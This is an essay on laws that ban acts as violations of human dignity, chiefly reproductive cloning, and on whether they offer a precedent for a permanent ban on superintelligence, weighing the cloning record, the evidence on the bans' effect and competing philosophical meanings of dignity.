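# Bans grounded in human dignity, from reproductive cloning to organ sales, as precedents for a permanent ban on superintelligence

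## What a dignity-based ban is, and why cloning is cited in the debate on superintelligence

A dignity-based ban is a law that prohibits an act on the stated ground that it violates human dignity. The best-known example is the ban on human reproductive cloning, which means creating a child with nearly the same genes as another person, living or dead. Many countries also forbid the sale of organs, paid surrogacy or heritable changes to an embryo's genes, partly on the same ground. Opponents of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, cite the cloning ban as proof that governments can stop a profitable technology.

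Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, made this argument in The World's October 2025 radio interview *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. Asked whether regulation was still possible, he replied that people wrongly assume that any technology promising enough profit and power will get built. He said that anyone able to make a million clones of a person, with improved DNA, could earn a fortune, but that after discussion in the 1970s, scientists and the public concluded that the idea was "just disgusting" and could "cause us to lose control over our species". Cloning "got super stigmatized and eventually banned", he said, and the host had never met a human clone on the street. He concluded that "we've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before" and "can do it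 again".

The argument from cloning rests on five claims, each of which could be wrong separately: human cloning would have been profitable, people found it repugnant, their repugnance led to legal bans, nobody cloned a human, and the same sequence could stop superintelligence.

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, also lists human cloning among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, includes it with biological and chemical weapons as an existing red line. The example is mainly used to answer claims that superintelligence is inevitable. Tegmark reports that the heads of AI companies tell him in private that it more or less is. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, collected the same claim about cloning from issues of WIRED published between 1997 and 2002. Richard Seed, a physicist who had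 announced that he would clone a human, wrote there in 1998, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." A February 2001 cover story predicted a human clone within twelve months. None appeared, and Karpf thinks that promises of human-level AI deserve the same suspicion. Cloning is a counterexample to the rule that whatever can be done will be done, but much more evidence is needed to show that a ban would work on a different technology.

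### Dignity and risk

A dignity-based ban would still apply even if the banned act were proven safe. The stated reason for a risk-based ban is expected harm, so that reason disappears once someone shows that the act is safe.

Cloning has attracted both kinds. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) rests the ethical case "first and foremost on human dignity", which it says is endangered by instrumentalisation, the use of a person as a means to someone else's ends. It says that cloning would remain unjustified even in a future case where it seemed not to instrumentalise the child. It adds that everyone has an interest in keeping the make-up of their own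 genes essentially random, and no laboratory result could answer an objection of that sort.

Four years later an American panel also recommended a ban, but for reasons that laboratory research could overturn. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) called the practice "dangerous and likely to fail" and expressly declined to judge whether it would be acceptable if it were safe. To prove it safe, the panel said, researchers would have to reduce abnormalities in cloned animals to the level seen in existing fertility treatment (or show that humans differ from other animals in this respect), find ways to confirm that a cloned human embryo was developing normally, and learn to monitor the pregnancy for defects.

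Most real laws and proposals mix the two grounds. The preamble to the European protocol has a clause on dignity followed by one on "serious difficulties of a medical, psychological and social nature". When President Clinton proposed a federal ban in June 1997, he appealed both to the "God-given individuality" of each person and to the lives of children who would die in failed experiments (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997). His advisers on the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997) had agreed only that cloning was unsafe "at this time", and *Recommendations of the Commission* left the moral and religious objections for further debate. The Witherspoon Council, a private bioethics group, called cloning to produce children "inherently unethical" in The New Atlantis' *Part Five*, and in the same passage called the first attempts dangerous.

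Mixing safety with dignity makes obvious political sense because safety arguments persuade people who share no view of dignity. But if the technique improves, the safety argument weakens, the ban loses some of its supporters, and anyone who wants to keep the law must win on dignity alone.

### Permanent bans and moratoriums

How long a ban lasts is separate from the reason for it. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A permanent ban has no built-in end, though a legislature can still repeal it. The European protocol has no expiry date either, but any state can withdraw from it on little more than three months' notice.

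The American commission of 1997 asked Congress for a moratorium with a sunset clause, under which the prohibition would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. The ETC Group, which campaigns on the social effects of new technologies, objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all", since the clause would give the biotechnology industry time to let the outcry fade. The National Research Council's panel also wanted a review within five years, but its ban would stay in place by default. The panel said legislators should reconsider the ban only if a new scientific review found cloning likely to be safe and effective and a broad national dialogue favoured reopening the question.

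The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) contains the main argument for making a ban permanent. Supporters of the first of its two proposals warned that a "mere moratorium" on cloning children might waste society's best chance to ban the practice permanently before anyone had cloned a child. Scientists have often preferred a temporary moratorium. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) reports that 18 scientists and ethicists asked governments in 2019 for a ban of about five years on heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. They said explicitly that they did not want a permanent ban.

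Both conditional and permanent bans have now been proposed for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) lists dignity among the concerns but calls for a prohibition that could end once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The National Research Council's panel set very similar conditions for cloning. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American bill that would prohibit superintelligence permanently (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and more than 70 British lawmakers backed a ban that their government opposes (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

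### How cloning works

The cloning laws make little sense without the technique behind them, which is nuclear transfer.

1. Researchers take an egg cell and remove its nucleus, which contains the chromosomes.
2. They put in the nucleus of an ordinary body cell from the animal they want to copy.
3. They stimulate the rebuilt egg so that it starts to divide.
4. After several divisions it becomes a blastocyst, an early embryo of 64 to 200 cells.

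The procedure is the same up to this point, whatever its purpose. In reproductive cloning, doctors would then place the blastocyst in a uterus, where it could grow into a fetus. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take the blastocyst apart after four or five days and grow stem cells from it, and no pregnancy begins.

Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. *Dolly the sheep and the human cloning debate twenty years later*, in The Conversation, explains that one sheep supplied a mammary cell, another supplied the egg, and a third carried the lamb. It took 277 tries. A clone made this way has almost the same genes as the original, but the egg contributes a few of its own from outside the nucleus (the mitochondrial genes). To account for this, the European protocol defines genetic identity as having "the same nuclear gene set". It also covers embryo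 splitting, a different method that artificially copies the way identical twins form. A human clone would still be a separate person, because different wombs and different lives produce different individuals, even from the same genes.

Most of the legal trouble has come from what follows step four, when a cloned embryo can be either transferred to a uterus or used for research. A legislator who wants to prevent cloned children can forbid making any cloned embryo, which also stops the research, or forbid only the transfer, which still allows cloned embryos in laboratories. All 17 members of the President's Council who gave a view wanted to ban reproductive cloning. When they considered research cloning by itself, seven would have allowed it with regulation, seven would have banned it, and three preferred a moratorium.

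### The laws that followed Dolly

Ian Wilmut and his team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced Dolly's birth in February 1997. Politicians reacted within days. Members of Congress introduced one bill on 27 February and two more on 4 March, according to *International response to Dolly*, a law journal article. Also on 4 March, Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, but his order did not cover privately funded research. The European Parliament held an emergency debate on 11 March, and by August at least thirteen American states had drafted bills. The Center for Public Integrity cites a poll from the period in which 89 percent of Americans called human cloning morally unacceptable.

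The Council of Europe, an organisation of 40 states at the time, opened a treaty for signature on 12 January 1998, less than eleven months after the announcement. Britain did not sign. Laurance reported in *The Independent* that Britain had not yet joined the parent convention, and that a health department spokeswoman said British law already prohibited reproductive cloning. Japan, India and most European countries went on to ban cloning or put the research under legal supervision. In the United States, where the first bills had appeared, Congress tried to legislate in 1998 and again in 2001–2002 but passed nothing. The President's Council noted that nearly everyone supported a ban on cloning children, but that the two sides could not agree about research cloning.

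Tegmark's chronology is loose, since he puts the decisive discussion in the 1970s and most of the laws came two decades later, after Dolly the sheep showed that cloning was possible and prompted governments to legislate. His order of events, with disapproval coming before the laws, holds up better. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) refers to the Assembly's own 1986 recommendation, which had already called on governments to forbid the creation of identical human beings.

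### The precedents and the strength of demand

The first step in Tegmark's argument, that cloning would have been very profitable, looks like the weakest. He supports it with an imagined business. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell scientist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, says in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* that "no one's really suggested any good reason for doing it". Even the WIRED writer who expected a clone within the year described "a market that doesn't quite exist yet", in a passage that Karpf quotes. The 1997 commission did think there were some arguably compelling cases for trying, so there was some demand. But a ban on something few people want is an easy test. Several rich companies are trying to build superintelligence, so anyone drafting a ban on it needs precedents where demand was stronger.

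It is clearer who would want heritable genome editing. The geneticist Eric Lander told Scientific American that he could see an argument for allowing it when parents would otherwise unavoidably pass on an inherited disease. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* reports that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Organs, surrogacy and donor eggs already have many buyers. The ratings of demand below are rough, and the prohibitions vary by country.

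| Precedent | What the bans forbid | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Making a child with the same nuclear genes as another person | Weak; most people who want a child have easier routes |
| Heritable genome editing | Changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the child can pass the change on | Moderate; parents at risk of passing on a disease, and perhaps later parents who want chosen traits |
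| Blinding lasers | Laser weapons designed to blind people permanently | Limited; some armies were interested but had other weapons |
| Embryo research | In some countries, creating embryos for research; in others, growing them beyond a fixed age, often 14 days | Strong among scientists and patient groups |
| Organ sales | Paying for an organ, or selling one, for transplant | Very strong; patients may die waiting |
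| Surrogacy and donor eggs | Depending on the country, the practice itself or only payment for it | Strong; people who cannot otherwise have a child |

The ban on blinding lasers differs from the others because it belongs to the law of war, where the usual objection is unnecessary suffering rather than a violation of human dignity. It is still a rare example of states giving up a weapon early.

Three verdicts are possible on any of these bans. A ban has *held* if it prevented an act that would otherwise have happened. It has *eroded* if its scope shrank through exceptions, repeal or evasion. It is *symbolic* if it changed little conduct. It is hardest to establish that a ban has held, because that depends on what people would have done without the law. Nobody seriously disputes Tegmark's count of zero human clones, and *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) reports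 no scientific evidence that anyone has ever cloned a person. But one would also expect zero clones if hardly anyone had wanted one or known how to make one safely, in which case the ban would be symbolic.

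## Judging whether a ban has held: the record on reproductive cloning

We can credit the laws for the absence of human clones only if we have reason to think that somebody could have made a clone, wanted to, and held back because it was illegal. Five questions help to check whether a ban has stopped people in this way.

1. *Was the act feasible?* If nobody knew how to do it, the law had nothing to prevent.
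2. *Did anyone want it enough to pay?* A ban on something with no buyers is easy to keep.
3. *Would a breach come to light?* If not, a clean record may only mean that the breaches stayed secret.
4. *Did conduct differ where no ban applied?* If people abstained just as much in countries without a ban, the law was probably not the main reason.
5. *Did the law, or something else, make the difference?* Lack of money, professional rules, disgust and better alternatives can also stop a technology.

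The answers can change over time. Human cloning went from impossible to very difficult while most of the laws stayed the same, so we can compare the years before and after it became possible.

### Whether anyone could have cloned a human

Human cloning was further off than Dolly's birth made it seem. About 90 percent of the 277 cloned sheep embryos failed before they could be transferred to a womb. Primates proved much harder to clone. Human and monkey eggs rebuilt by nuclear transfer divided a few times and died before reaching the five or six days of growth needed to obtain stem cells.

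The first report of stem cells from cloned human embryos came from the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk in March 2004, according to Greely's *Human reproductive cloning* (2020). Hwang announced 11 more cell lines a year later, but by December 2005 the work had turned out to be entirely fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon achieved the first real success with human embryos in 2013, having practised for years on monkey eggs and found that adding caffeine to the culture medium helped. The figures below come from Greely and from The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues against cloning.

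| Year reported | Species | Eggs or embryos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Sheep | 277 embryos | One live birth (Dolly) |
| 2007 | Monkey | More than 15,000 eggs over several years | Stem cells, no births |
| 2010 | Rhesus monkey | 67 embryos transferred to ten females | Five pregnancies, no births |
| 2013 | Human | About one embryo in five became a blastocyst | Stem cells; nobody attempted a pregnancy |
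| 2014 | Human, from adult cells | About one egg in ten expected to become a blastocyst | Stem cells; nobody attempted a pregnancy |
| 2018 | Monkey | About 80 embryos | Six pregnancies, two live births |

The 2018 monkeys, from a Chinese group led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu, were the first primates cloned by Dolly's method. In 2020 researchers reported further macaque clones that were healthy and showed no signs of abnormal development. According to Tangermann, in *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*, scientists have so far cloned primates only from fetal cells, whereas copying a living adult human would require starting from an adult cell.

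Two births from about 80 embryos is one birth for every 40. If human blastocysts did equally well, and between a tenth and a fifth of eggs became blastocysts, one cloned child would take roughly 200 to 400 donated eggs and about three pregnancies, two of which would fail. Nobody could have cloned a human before 2013. Since 2018 a skilled team could probably have done it, but few doctors would accept so many failed pregnancies.

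### Who wanted a clone

In the years after Dolly, several people announced that they would clone a human. Richard Seed, the physicist whom WIRED published in 1998, received wide coverage but seems not to have followed through. Two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised the first clone within two years. Both said they had started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. Zavos was still talking about his efforts in 2008, but by then he drew little attention.

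The Raëlians, a religious group who said aliens had commanded them to clone humans, went furthest. About three months after the news of Dolly, they founded a company, Clonaid, under the biochemist Brigitte Boisselier. It ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the Food and Drug Administration stopped it, and then moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It allowed no independent tests, supposedly to protect the families' privacy, and few people believed it.

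WIRED took this scene seriously. Karpf describes its March 1998 cover, which presented a blond child as a clone born in 1999 and advertised a short story in which University of Pennsylvania biologists had secretly made her. For the 2001 cover story, the magazine interviewed Michael Bishop, president of the biotechnology company Infigen. He insisted that somebody had already cloned a human, on the grounds that it was "too bloody easy". Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and shut down.

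All of these people were promising something that no laboratory could then do, so their failure is no evidence that the law works. There has been some demand for cloning, but never enough to make a market. WIRED's 2001 story featured one likely customer, a wealthy father who wanted his dead son back. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, thought the most likely customers were rich people with big egos.

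The medical reasons for cloning are weaker than they first appear, because couples have other options. If both partners carry the recessive gene for Tay-Sachs disease, each child they conceive has a one-in-four chance of having the disease, whereas a clone of either parent would be a healthy carrier. But the couple can also avoid the disease by using donor sperm or a donor egg, or by testing their embryos and transferring an unaffected one. The New Atlantis takes the wish for exceptional children more seriously. A single gene associated with intelligence accounts for only about 0.3 IQ points, so an ambitious parent might reasonably prefer copying a brilliant person's whole genome to editing a few genes. This preference could create demand for cloning if it ever became safe, but so far that demand is hypothetical.

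### Whether a secret clone would come to light

A cloned child could probably grow up unnoticed. The child would look like any other, and only a genetic comparison with the person who supplied the nucleus would prove that the child was a clone, so nobody could completely rule out Clonaid's claims.

The work of producing the child would be much harder to hide. Someone would have to collect hundreds of eggs and find several women willing to carry the pregnancies. Karpf points out that the biologists in WIRED's story would have had to lie to their institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, and falsify internal documents such as their annual reviews. People able to do it would also tend to want the credit. He Jiankui's gene-edited babies became public knowledge in November 2018, and Hwang's fraud lasted less than two years. So we would probably know about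 a successful clone by now, though a private clinic working for one discreet billionaire is harder to rule out than a university team.

### Greely's puzzle: countries without a ban

Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, noticed that announcements about cloning babies stopped just when they might have become credible. When he wrote in February 2020, scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years, and cloned monkeys had been alive for two. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to make a cloned baby. He was more surprised that nobody had even announced a plan to.

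New legislation cannot explain why the cloning announcements stopped, because roughly the same laws were in force then as when Seed, Antinori and Clonaid made their promises. Many countries had never banned reproductive cloning (the United States still has no federal ban, and the United Nations declaration on the subject is not binding). Most existing bans were older than the announcements of the early 2000s and had not changed much since.

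This comparison is weak, though, because a country with no cloning statute may still have regulators who can stop a cloning project, as the Food and Drug Administration did in West Virginia. Countries with no such obstacles may lack embryologists and equipment. A fair test would need a place with excellent laboratories and complete legal freedom. Clonaid's venture in the Bahamas was not such a test, since Clonaid had no working method. The evidence from countries without bans suggests that the law is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that the law had no effect.

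Greely offers no solution of his own. He would like to believe that people learned from scientists and ethicists that a clone is never an exact copy of a person, but he doubts it, because "recent years have not been kind to the idea that people listen to experts".

### Law, careers, disgust and danger

Legal risk and disgrace are unlikely to be the only reasons that nobody is known to have cloned a human embryo and started a pregnancy with it since 2013, because they did not stop He Jiankui from editing embryos. Three children were born from his work, which he did when editing embryos was widely condemned, risky for the children and likely to end his career. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison at the end of 2019. The sentence may have frightened others, but it came too late to explain why there were no known cloned pregnancies in the previous six years.

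Professional penalties must still have deterred most scientists. Karpf notes that a whole research team would be risking their careers, since the university would fire everyone involved, tenured or not, and the junior researchers would never find another post. This explains why Mitalipov's colleagues and rivals kept to stem cell research, but it explains less about people outside universities, such as the Raëlians, who had no academic careers to lose.

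Stigma is hard to separate from these penalties, because universities punish what their members and the public find repugnant. Disgust at the technique itself has faded somewhat. Several companies now clone customers' dogs, and a champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies for years. No one has gone from cloning pets to cloning people, which suggests that the stigma attaches to cloned children in particular, or that pet owners want something from cloning that parents do not.

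The danger to the child is a strong reason for any competent doctor to refuse. As of 2010, only 1 to 3 percent of cloned animal embryos transferred to females led to live births, and many of the surviving animals were ill. A survey of published studies, cited by The New Atlantis, found that a median of 44 percent of cloned cattle had defects after birth, commonly in the kidneys, liver or heart, though the rate in mice and pigs was usually 10 percent or less. Antinori and Zavos promised clones despite the danger, but it would worry the women they needed to carry the pregnancies. Danger is also the explanation most likely to weaken with time, and pet-cloning companies already claim that their methods keep getting safer.

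### Reprogrammed cells

The best scientific reason to clone human embryos was to get stem cells that carried a patient's own DNA, not to produce babies. The patient's immune system should not reject tissue grown from such cells. Cloning was the only known way to get them until 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka found another. He added several genes to ordinary mouse cells, which made them behave like embryonic stem cells, able to turn into any tissue in the body. A year later, he and James Thomson each did the same with human cells. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells takes no eggs or embryos and is far simpler than cloning.

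When Mitalipov cloned a human embryo in 2013, a substitute for embryo cloning in medicine had already existed for six years. Laboratories therefore had less reason to spend the next decade improving the technique, which would also have made reproductive cloning easier.

A recent case suggests that the substitute may also attract some people who would otherwise want to clone themselves out of vanity. Greely had named billionaires seeking immortality among the people most likely to clone themselves. In July 2026 Bryan Johnson, a wealthy entrepreneur known for trying to reverse his own ageing, announced that he had "cloned" himself as a newborn. Landymore's *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* (2026) explains that he had only had some of his cells reprogrammed, in the hope of growing replacement tissue and organs. Johnson later clarified that "baby Bryan" was not a human clone,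 according to The Express Tribune's *Bryan Johnson claims he has 'cloned' himself using stem cells* (2026). He did not need a cloned embryo for this, but nobody can yet reliably grow a transplantable organ from such cells, so he has paid mostly for the prospect of future treatment.

### Karpf's explanation: funding and institutions

Karpf gives most of the credit to money and institutions. He argues that real breakthroughs need laboratories, equipment and a community of researchers who check one another's work, all of which are expensive. In his view, WIRED's writers believed instead in a heroic scientist who breaks the rules and drags everyone else into the future. Drawing on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, he says that venture capitalists will fund a hundred companies expecting three to succeed, but will not pay for basic research whose outcome nobody can estimate, so governments pay for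 it. When Clinton and other leaders refused to fund human cloning, research grew where there was money, such as in gene therapy and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

This account explains the first fifteen years well. Seed and Clonaid had neither the money nor the colleagues to solve a problem that took Mitalipov's group thousands of eggs. It works less well after 2018, because scientists had by then cloned human embryos and produced live cloned monkeys, and the remaining risk was closer to one that a rich individual could pay to take. Karpf partly addresses this when he says that the case for cloning people was never compelling on its merits, but that argument is about weak demand rather than funding.

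The law also plays a larger part in his explanation than it might seem to. A refusal to fund research is a political decision, made for the same reasons as a ban, and he counts "regulatory roadblocks" among the things that prevent breakthroughs. Perhaps the bans had most of their effect indirectly, because universities and funders concluded from them that human cloning had no future.

### Proposals since 2025

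Interest in copying human bodies has revived a little, but for medicine and research rather than reproduction. In *Ethically Sourced "Spare" Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025) discussed using stem cells to make "bodyoids", human or animal bodies with no capacity for consciousness or perception. These could supply organs and replace some research on animals and people. The proposal would need large scientific advances, and Charlesworth and colleagues call the ethical concerns about human bodyoids substantial.

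Mullin (2026), in *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing*, reported in March that R3 Bio, a Californian start-up, wanted to grow structures with all the typical organs except a brain. Its cofounder Alice Gilman said the long-term goal was a human version. A week later MIT Technology Review reported that the founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" as backup bodies into which ageing or ill people might one day have their brains transplanted. R3 called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", though Gilman added that the team reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions".

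No one has reported an attempt. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) quotes R3's website in August as saying that the company works with microscopic structures in cell culture, not live primates, and adds that R3 never said whether the coverage was accurate. Jose Cibelli, who tried to clone human embryos in the early 2000s, told MIT Technology Review, in remarks Tangermann repeats, that it would be illegal and unsafe, and that with no artificial womb available, a woman would have to agree to carry an abnormal fetus. Greely told Wired that he expected a strong "yuck factor", depending partly on what the results looked like.

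R3 shows that investors will fund a company whose founder talks about such things, which Seed never achieved. It also shows that demand can shift from cloned children to bodies without minds. People who want such bodies may argue that a ban written to protect the dignity of cloned children does not apply.

### Tegmark's history against the record

There was an early debate about cloning, as Tegmark told The World. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan said after Dolly that every argument made against cloning had already been anticipated in the 1970s. But not all scientists had opposed cloning. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg listed possible benefits in 1966, and in 1972 the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer wrote that it could preserve "the finest genotypes that arise in our species". The debate also didn't stop a working technology, because nobody could clone a mammal from an adult cell for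 another quarter of a century.

Tegmark's imagined business also combined two techniques, cloning and gene editing. Nobody has cloned a person, but fewer people wanted cloning than gene editing. He Jiankui altered the DNA of embryos that became children, and companies are still pursuing the idea. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports on Origin Genomics, a New York start-up that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

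### Verdict

The ban on reproductive cloning has been largely symbolic so far. This is close to certain for the years before 2013, because nobody could have cloned a human then. For the years since, confidence should be moderate at best. Weak demand, the danger to the child and the arrival of reprogrammed cells can together explain most of the apparent absence of human cloning, even without the law. In the one documented case of a government stopping a cloning project, the Raëlians moved to the Bahamas.

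The main reason for doubt is that the bans may have kept demand weak. In vitro fertilisation also caused some indignation when the first baby was born in 1978, but this wore off as the technique spread. If clinics had been free to work openly on cloning after 1997, they might have made it safer, and the birth of a few healthy children might have made it respectable. If so, the early laws prevented a market from forming, and the ban held. The best evidence for this would be a capable, well-funded team that wanted to clone a child and gave up because of the law, but no such team has come to light.

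## Stating the ground: what human dignity can and cannot justify

If cloning were safe, a ban on it would have to rest mainly on human dignity. But lawyers and philosophers use that term for several ideas, which conflict over whom the law should protect and whether that person may refuse the protection. A ban that doesn't specify which idea it relies on leaves the choice to the courts.

### What dignity can mean

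Most legal uses of the word "dignity" go back to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means to our own ends. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip. Steinbock (2006) explains in *Reproductive Cloning* that torture and humiliation plainly break Kant's rule. So do deception, coercion and exploitation, because they treat people in ways nobody could in principle consent to.

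German lawyers turned Kant's rule into a test for courts, known as the object formula. The German constitution of 1949 opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, and later parliaments may not amend that principle away. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig proposed that a state violates dignity when it degrades a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula but warned in 1970 that it gives only general guidance. Governments often treat people as objects of the law without regard to their wishes, as when they collect taxes, and this is usually legitimate.

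In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*, Beyleveld and Brownsword describe two opposed conceptions of dignity. In the first, dignity as empowerment, dignity is the reason people have rights, so respecting it means protecting their choices. In the second, dignity as constraint, dignity can limit people's choices even when they choose freely and hurt nobody else. They build their own account on the work of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who derived rights from what anyone needs in order to act.

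Some writers also speak of the dignity of the human species. On this view, an act can be wrong because it changes what it is to be human, even if no individual has grounds for complaint. Leon Kass, the best-known American opponent of cloning and later chair of the President's Council on Bioethics, often argues this way. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), he tells readers to judge cloning "as if the future of our humanity hangs in the balance". Opponents of superintelligence who appeal to dignity often mean something similar.

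These meanings lead to different laws, mainly because they give different weight to consent.

| Meaning | Whom it protects | Does free consent remove the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's rule | The person whom someone else is using | Often |
| Object formula | Anyone whom the state, or someone it ought to restrain, reduces to an object | Disputed |
| Dignity as empowerment | The person making the choice | Usually |
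| Dignity as constraint | The person, even against their wishes, and shared standards of conduct | No |
| Dignity of the species | Humanity as a whole, including later generations | No, since nobody can consent for humanity |

### Repugnance as evidence

Kass begins with the words he heard most often about human cloning, such as "grotesque" and "revolting", which believers and atheists used alike. He admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thinks that in important cases revulsion expresses wisdom that people cannot fully explain through reason. He says few people could give a complete argument against incest between consenting adults, yet we don't think less of their horror for that. He concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss widespread repugnance has to show that it is mere timidity or superstition.

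The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Kass's appeal to repugnance by pointing out that people find colonoscopies disgusting without thinking they are wrong. An article in The New Atlantis replies that Kass wrote of repugnance, which includes moral disapproval, rather than disgust. This correction is fair, but the same article concedes that racists have also felt moral repugnance, so the feeling alone cannot settle whether a practice is wrong. Repugnance may be a good reason to look for an argument against a practice before allowing it, but a legislator who wants a permanent ban has to find that argument.

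### The argument against a safe clone

Kass and the President's Council give many overlapping reasons, but the core of their case can be stated as four premises and a conclusion.

1. People have an interest in starting life with a genetic identity that nobody has lived with before them.
2. Adults who choose a child's whole genome treat the child as a product and place themselves above it.
3. Nobody may impose this on a child, who cannot consent.
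4. The freedom to have children does not include the freedom to have them in this way.
5. So a government may forbid cloning even if it becomes physically safe.

Identical twins share a genome and seem none the worse for it, which is the obvious objection to the claim about genetic identity. Steinbock thinks the worry rests on genetic determinism, the mistaken belief that genes alone settle who a person will be. She writes that a clone of Michael Jordan would no doubt be athletic but might prefer ballet. The President's Council on Bioethics replied that twins begin life together, before either has shown what their genes can lead to. A clone would grow up after someone else had lived with the same genes, and would know about that person's talents, baldness, illnesses and perhaps cause of death.

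Ruth Macklin, a bioethicist who testified in favour of cloning in 1997, insisted that nobody should clone an adult without that adult's consent. Kass asks defenders of cloning why the donor would have any right to object if genes have so little to do with identity.

The Council's reply is reasonable, but it shifts the objection from the child's genes to the family. The New Atlantis says that the difference between twins and clones lies in what parents will expect. It cites Gregory Pence, a supporter of cloning, who imagined a cloned son telling his father that he too could have published his book on James Joyce if he had tried harder. Such expectations could burden a child, but whether they would is a question for psychologists. If cloned children turned out to be as happy as others, the objection would lose most of its force. A drafter who relies on it partly returns to a risk-based ban,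 with mental harm in place of physical harm.

The claim that a cloned child would be a product is more distinctive, and the dignity case depends mostly on it. The Council contrasted begetting a child with making one. Two people who conceive a child do not decide what the child will be like, so the child arrives "as an unmade gift, not as a product". The parents arrived the same way, so the child is their equal. The parents of a clone would choose its entire genome in advance. Kass holds that a maker always stands above the thing made, however good it is, so he considers cloning a form of despotism even if the parents are kind.

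Steinbock answers that a cloned baby would be a human being with the same dignity as any other, not a manufactured object. She agrees that parents should not try to design their children, but she sees this as a worry about parenting, not dignity. Infertile couples already choose egg and sperm donors for their traits, and this has not made them tyrants. She describes a couple in which the husband has no viable sperm and neither partner wants to use a donor's. If they cloned the husband, their son would be genetically related to his father, and his mother would have carried him. They would want a child of their own, and his particular genome would be incidental.

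The Council had considered a similar couple and said that, whatever their motive, they would still be deciding that the boy should be his father's near-twin. Kass expects that in practice a doctor with a financial stake in cloning would show such a couple a catalogue of healthier and more talented donors. But the Council weakened its case by conceding that selecting an existing genome is not yet designing a new one, and that cloning a child might be morally defensible in exceptional cases, though it did not think hard cases should determine the law.

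Kass supports the distinction between begetting and making with a philosophy of sex, marriage and mortality. He blames feminism, the gay rights movement and easy divorce for making cloning harder to oppose. Many people who want to ban cloning would reject all of that. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered a version that rests on fewer assumptions. *The Future of Human Nature*, his book mainly about genetic enhancement, argues that free and equal people must be able to see themselves as authors of their own lives. A daughter can challenge her upbringing and eventually reject it, but she cannot do the same with a genome that another person selected for her, and she can never reverse her relationship with that person.

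The usual objection to Habermas is that no child chooses its genes, so a clone would be no less free than anyone else. He would answer that another person chooses a clone's genes, rather than chance. His version of the dignity argument suits a legislature with members of many religions, because it starts from equality between people and needs no theory of marriage. The members would still have to agree that choosing someone's genes is a kind of power over that person, even when the genes are good.

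Nobody can consent to being created by cloning, because the clone does not exist beforehand. John Robertson, a law professor, argued that cloning cannot truly harm the clone, since the only alternative for that child was never to exist. The New Atlantis responds with a thought experiment in which a scientist exposes sperm and eggs to radiation, makes embryos from them and finds women willing to carry the pregnancies. The resulting children could not have existed otherwise, but the scientist has plainly done something terrible to them. The Council concluded that because a child cannot consent to an exceptional risk, the people who want to clone must justify going ahead.

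The irradiated embryos example works because the children are ill. If cloning were safe, opponents would have to rely on another of Kass's suggestions, that a clone might grow up without the independence to judge his own origins, which is speculation about people who do not exist. Antinatalists, who think it wrong to create anyone, can keep the consent objection in full, but they must then apply it to every birth.

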